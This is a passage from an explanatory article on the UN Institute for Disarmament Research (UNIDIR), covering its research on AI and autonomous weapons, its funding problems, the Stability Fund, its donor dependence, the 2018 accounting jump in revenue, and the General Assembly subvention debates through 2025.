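UNIDIR argued that states may need to regulate such software and made a first survey of the familiar arms control tools that might help. This was the clearest change in its AI research, which had previously focused on weapons.

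UNIDIR also started a series of online tabletop exercises on autonomous weapons in September 2020, two months before Dwan left. By June 2021, when Geiss was director, 198 experts from 75 countries had discussed what happens when a machine takes over different steps in selecting and attacking a target. The GGE on autonomous weapons had few chances to meet formally in 2020, so the exercises helped keep the discussion going.

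### What did Dwan say about technology?

In UNIDIR's publications, Dwan wrote about technology mainly as a challenge for diplomacy. Her first report to the General Assembly predicted that dialogue would matter more as "new technologies bring new, non-State actors into arms control debates". Her second report described the institute's reforms as partly a response to the risks of innovation. These reports are institutional documents, so they may not show her personal emphasis.

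In her own closing remarks at the Innovations Dialogue, Dwan called it "the start of a conversation" that would last for years. In her signed introduction to UNIDIR's fortieth-anniversary booklet, she asked how the world can "harness the potential of technology while also managing its risks", but did not mention AI. She gave more space to the principle that every state should be able to take an equal part in disarmament, with access to independent expertise.

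A more specific, unsigned section of the booklet puts the risk of nuclear use higher than at almost any time since the Cold War. It lists AI, offensive cyber capabilities, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons as reasons nuclear deterrence was becoming less predictable, and also blames the decline of arms control between Russia and the United States. This was UNIDIR's position under Dwan, whether or not she wrote the passage.

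### How big was the turn to technology?

Conventional arms remained UNIDIR's largest programme, with 13 of the 31 publications that Dwan listed for June 2018 to April 2019, compared with seven for security and technology. In the same period UNIDIR helped Burkina Faso, Liberia and Niger plan better control of their weapons and ammunition. It also began studying urban violence in January 2019, the month the technology programme opened.

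UNIDIR made gender a programme in August 2018, five months before technology, although it had been working on the subject since 2016. That September the institute joined Canada, Ireland and Namibia in founding a group to promote gender equality in disarmament. When the trustees discussed new lines of research in 2019, they concentrated on gender, urban violence and compliance with treaties on weapons of mass destruction. They said arms control should take account of AI, but as part of a broader comment about new technologies.

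UNIDIR also studied AI outside the technology programme, in its work on nuclear weapons, which included the role of autonomy in early-warning and command systems. Within the technology programme, AI and autonomy formed one of three lines of work in 2020. The others were cyber security and new developments in science, which that year meant the life sciences. The life sciences were also the theme of the second Innovations Dialogue, which UNIDIR held online for about 600 participants.

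## How was UNIDIR paid for, and did its finances become secure?

When Jarmo Sareva became director in January 2015, UNIDIR could raise money for research but not for the office that ran it. It had spent $2.79 million in 2014 and received only $2.45 million. In his first report to the General Assembly, published that July, he told states that they would have to secure the institute's future or accept that it would "cease its substantive operations". The accounts support his warning, although he was asking for money and so had reason to exaggerate.

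### What went wrong in 2015?

UNIDIR had two budgets. One paid for research projects, which donors funded willingly. The other, the institutional operations budget, paid for the director, four other staff, and the accounting and reporting that every project required. Project money grew from about $445,000 in 2003 to $2.45 million in 2013. Over the same decade, contributions that UNIDIR could spend as it liked rose only from $313,000 to $373,000.

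The office needed $1.3 million for 2016. States had given $475,000 in unearmarked money in 2014, and the UN's regular budget supplied a subvention of about $289,000 a year. UNIDIR's overhead charges on projects had brought in $322,000 in 2013. At those rates it would have been over $200,000 short. It couldn't easily raise the overheads, because the UN's Geneva office charged its own fee on everything UNIDIR spent, and donors felt they were paying twice.

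The UN's move to its Umoja software made the problem urgent. Donors often held back the last instalment of a grant until UNIDIR had finished the work, so the institute had to cover the costs in the meantime. Under Umoja, which UNIDIR was due to join in November 2015, a project could borrow only from unearmarked funds. The office already needed those funds, so UNIDIR could win a grant and still lack the cash to carry out the project.

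Sareva's main remedy was the Stability Fund, which UNIDIR set up in January 2015 with a target of $1 million. A project could borrow from it and repay the money when its donor paid. Australia gave the first $100,000 and Switzerland another $60,000, and the fund had all the money it needed by the end of 2016.

UNIDIR had also been cutting costs. In a statement to the First Committee, UNIDIR (2015) listed the loss of 4.5 positions and the outsourcing of IT, communications and publications. Some of these savings predate Sareva, since the institute downgraded the deputy director's post in 2011.

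A year later, in *Statement during Thematic Discussion on Disarmament Machinery*, Sareva (2016) reminded the committee that his previous speech had been mostly about money, then gave better news. His United Nations report on 2016 describes the institute's footing as "more stable than it has been for some time". But the Stability Fund only lent money, so it could not pay salaries permanently.

In December 2015 the General Assembly asked for the independent assessment and a one-off increase in the subvention for 2018 and 2019. The Secretary-General proposed an extra $1.52 million over the two years, including $300,000 for the assessment. A United Nations budget committee remarked on the size of the request compared with the existing two-year subvention of $550,000. The General Assembly endorsed the committee's conclusions on the subvention in *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme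 budget for the biennium 2018–2019* (2017). The assessment went ahead, but UNIDIR received only $271,900 from the regular budget in 2018, less than the year before.

### Gifts, grants and the subvention

Dwan's first United Nations report puts UNIDIR's 2017 revenue at $3.18 million. Governments, foundations and other donors gave $2.77 million of this. The subvention was $297,500, or 9 per cent.

Donors earmarked 82 per cent of their contributions for specific projects in 2017. Earmarking lets donors see exactly what they have paid for, but UNIDIR cannot move the money when something unexpected happens. For example, it had no dedicated funds for helping the Conference on Disarmament's working groups in 2018. Delegations also asked for advice throughout the year, and UNIDIR usually gave it at a loss. The main exception was paid consultancy for certain UN expert groups, which brought in $63,000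 in 2017.

The subvention is meant to protect UNIDIR's independence by paying for the director from a budget to which all UN members contribute. It had barely changed in cash terms since 2000, so inflation had eroded its value. By 2019, the standard cost of a director in Geneva was $321,400 a year, more than the whole subvention. UNIDIR's statute would have allowed a subvention of up to $1.4 million in 2017.

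### Did revenue really double in 2018?

| Year | Revenue | Spending | How UNIDIR counted pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.97 million | $2.07 million | When signed |
| 2016 | $3.28 million | $2.18 million | When signed |
| 2017 | $3.18 million | $2.31 million | When signed |
| 2018 | $7.51 million | $3.14 million | When signed |
| 2019 (projected that July) | $5.57 million | $4.63 million | When signed |
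| 2020 | $6.85 million | $6.09 million | When due |

UNIDIR's recorded revenue more than doubled in 2018, Dwan's first year, mostly because of a UN accounting rule. Under the rule, an organisation records all of a multi-year pledge in the year it signs the agreement, even if the cash will arrive later. In 2018 Norway pledged $3.16 million and the Netherlands $1.2 million, both for 2019 to 2021. About $2.1 million of Norway's pledge and $800,000 of the Netherlands' was for 2020 and 2021. Without that $2.9 million, revenue in 2018 would have been about $4.6 million, 45 per cent more than in 2017.

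Even this figure is generous, because it includes about $2.6 million that Norway, the Netherlands and Germany gave in 2018 for work in 2019. But earlier years also include advance payments. Germany's 2016 contribution, for example, included $849,000 for 2017. Removing the advances only from 2018 would make that year look worse than it was.

Spending is a better guide to how much UNIDIR was doing, and it rose by 36 per cent in 2018. In her second United Nations report, Dwan attributed part of the increase to the reforms, including staff training, communications and extra administrative help. Most of the rest came from growing research and advisory work, some of which she had inherited.

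UNIDIR could not freely use the surpluses in the table. Most of the $4.37 million surplus in 2018 was money that donors had already assigned to specific future work.

In the United Nations report on 2020, UNIDIR changed how it counted revenue, recording each instalment in the year it fell due. The apparent fall in revenue between 2018 and 2020 is therefore as misleading as the earlier jump. Spending in 2020 was over two and a half times its 2017 level, so the institute did grow.

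### Who paid for the technology work?

UNIDIR's accounts list each donor's contributions but don't divide them by subject, so they don't show how much the technology research cost. Germany is the donor most clearly connected with that research, having sponsored much of the work on autonomous weapons. It was also UNIDIR's largest donor in 2016 and 2017, when it gave 48 and 42 per cent of all voluntary contributions. UNIDIR was therefore most dependent on Germany at about the time it was writing the primers, although German money may have paid for work on other subjects too.

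Switzerland set up the Geneva Dialogue on Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace in April 2018, and UNIDIR led the part about states. Switzerland had a fairly clear interest in the project, which strengthened Geneva's position as a place to negotiate about technology. Microsoft gave UNIDIR $250,000 in 2020. The purpose isn't listed in the accounts, but a software company has an obvious stake in cyber norms, which UNIDIR was helping states to develop. The institute adopted principles for dealing with companies and foundations the same year.

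The states most opposed to an agreement on autonomous weapons mostly gave little. Russia contributed $100,000 in each of 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2020. The United States gave $10,000 in 2016 but is not on the contributor lists for the other three years, and Israel is not on any of the four lists. The United Kingdom gave $6,386 in 2018 and $328,895 in 2020.

There is little evidence that donors influenced UNIDIR's conclusions. France gave $160,000 in 2017, the year UNIDIR criticised the French definition of an autonomous weapon. Donors probably had more influence over which subjects UNIDIR studied, because unfunded proposals do not become papers. This influence is hard to detect in the publications.

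In 2019, according to the United Nations account of their meetings, the trustees acknowledged that relying on donors left UNIDIR open to the criticism that it was "driven by a very small number of donor States". They also thought it hindered sustained work with Africa, Asia and Latin America. They were arguing for a larger subvention at the time, but UNIDIR did rely heavily on a few donors, the three largest of which gave 65 per cent of voluntary contributions in 2017.

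By 2020 the top three donors' share had fallen to 53 per cent. The European Union, one of the three, gave just over $1 million and supported UNIDIR's research on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, so not all of the institute's growth came from technology.

### The assessment and the 83 actions

The independent assessors considered UNIDIR's credibility and its ability to bring people together a "unique asset" for disarmament. The Secretary-General drew on their work in a report that the United Nations (2018) published on 31 July 2018. He asked donors to give money for several years at a time, preferably unearmarked or tied only to a whole programme. He also wanted the subvention to cover four things:

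- the full cost of the director
- a second senior post, to certify spending and stand in for the director
- regular briefings for member states from every region
- three events a year in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies

UN officials told the trustees that this would cost $649,019 a year. The trustees recommended that amount for the 2021 budget.

Dwan turned the Secretary-General's recommendations into a plan of 83 actions, which the trustees endorsed in January 2019. By April UNIDIR had completed 64 per cent of the actions due that year and started another 20 per cent. These percentages count small administrative changes the same as big ones. The most important changes were to contracts, communications and the length of grants.

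UNIDIR moved its researchers from UN consultancy contracts to contracts run by the United Nations Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which manages projects and staff for other organisations. The new contracts cost more, but they were more attractive and flexible, and UNOPS took over most of the paperwork for recruitment and travel. UNIDIR spent $965,000 through UNOPS in 2019 and $2.2 million in 2020, over a third of its total spending that year.

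In September 2018 UNIDIR hired a communications officer, partly reversing the earlier cuts. Visits to its website rose by 125 per cent in 2020, when diplomats were also moving online because of the pandemic.

The agreements with Norway and the Netherlands allowed UNIDIR to plan its new programmes three years ahead. Dwan also set up a donor forum and tried to have contributions to UNIDIR count as development aid, which could open another source of government money. The OECD later agreed that they qualified.

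Despite these changes, donors still earmarked nearly 85 per cent of their contributions in 2018 and 84 per cent in 2020. These figures include money for whole programmes, which is less restrictive than the project grants of 2017, so UNIDIR had gained some freedom that the percentages do not reflect. But only 10 per cent of voluntary contributions in 2018 went to the institutional operations budget, and Dwan's new posts had made the office more expensive, with planned spending rising from $1.38 million in 2018 to $1.79 million in 2020.

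### What did the General Assembly do?

Member states had to approve the larger subvention. The request for 2020 was still $275,000, according to a United Nations account of the Assembly's budget committee. UNIDIR received $276,200, or 4 per cent of its income.

The General Assembly's five-yearly review came in December 2020, a month after Dwan left. In resolution 75/82, the Assembly welcomed UNIDIR's increased output but noted that the Secretary-General's recommendations had not been carried out. UNIDIR had made most of the changes within its own power, so this criticism applies mainly to the subvention. The Assembly invited the Secretary-General to propose an increase for 2022 and encouraged states to stop earmarking their contributions.

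The resolution also identified rent as a new burden. UNIDIR has its offices in the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. Under a new agreement with the UN's Geneva office, its charges for rent and administrative services came to $295,451. This was more than the subvention, so the UN was in effect taking back its whole grant. After the resolution, the Geneva office cut the rent so that it covered only the office's operating costs.

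Dwan left UNIDIR larger and better run, but its finances were still insecure. The institute signed no new multi-year agreements for its programmes in 2020, and the existing ones lasted only until the end of 2021. UNIDIR also expected the pandemic to reduce donations. It planned a $638,000 deficit for 2021 and planned to use past surpluses to keep its work going through 2022.

### The subvention and budget since 2020

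The Secretary-General proposed a subvention of $645,600 for 2022, more than double the previous amount and close to what the trustees had wanted. Even that would have covered only about a tenth of UNIDIR's spending in 2020. UNIDIR's report on 2021 still describes all of its programme work as dependent on voluntary contributions.

The feared decline does not seem to have lasted. In its report on 2023, UNIDIR calls 2022 a record-breaking year and describes its 2023 donors as the largest and most diverse group in its history. The number of donors reached another record in 2024, according to that year's United Nations report, but funding remained volatile and UNIDIR expected a harder 2025. Having more donors makes the institute less vulnerable if one withdraws, though it still cannot move earmarked money to other work.

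In December 2024 the UN General Assembly again appealed for unearmarked contributions and kept UNIDIR's reduced rent. It also invited the Secretary-General to assess the institute's finances, nine years after first asking for an assessment. A further increase in the subvention was under discussion in 2025.

By then the UN itself was short of cash. As the blogger casquebleu argues in *UN80*, cutting the budget cannot solve a shortage caused by members not paying, and the United States alone is responsible for 22 per cent of the regular budget. UNIDIR is partly protected because so little of its income comes from that budget. But the shortage threatens the money that helps pay for its director, and it makes a larger subvention harder to get.

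UN80, Guterres's plan to make the UN more efficient, could also affect the institute's independence. In its report on 2025, UNIDIR (2026) offers closer "strategic alignment" with UNODA while keeping the autonomy that its statute guarantees. The offer may be partly an attempt to avoid more drastic change. In 2012 and 2013 the UN Secretariat proposed merging the UN's research and training bodies, and UNIDIR kept its autonomy only because member states supported it.
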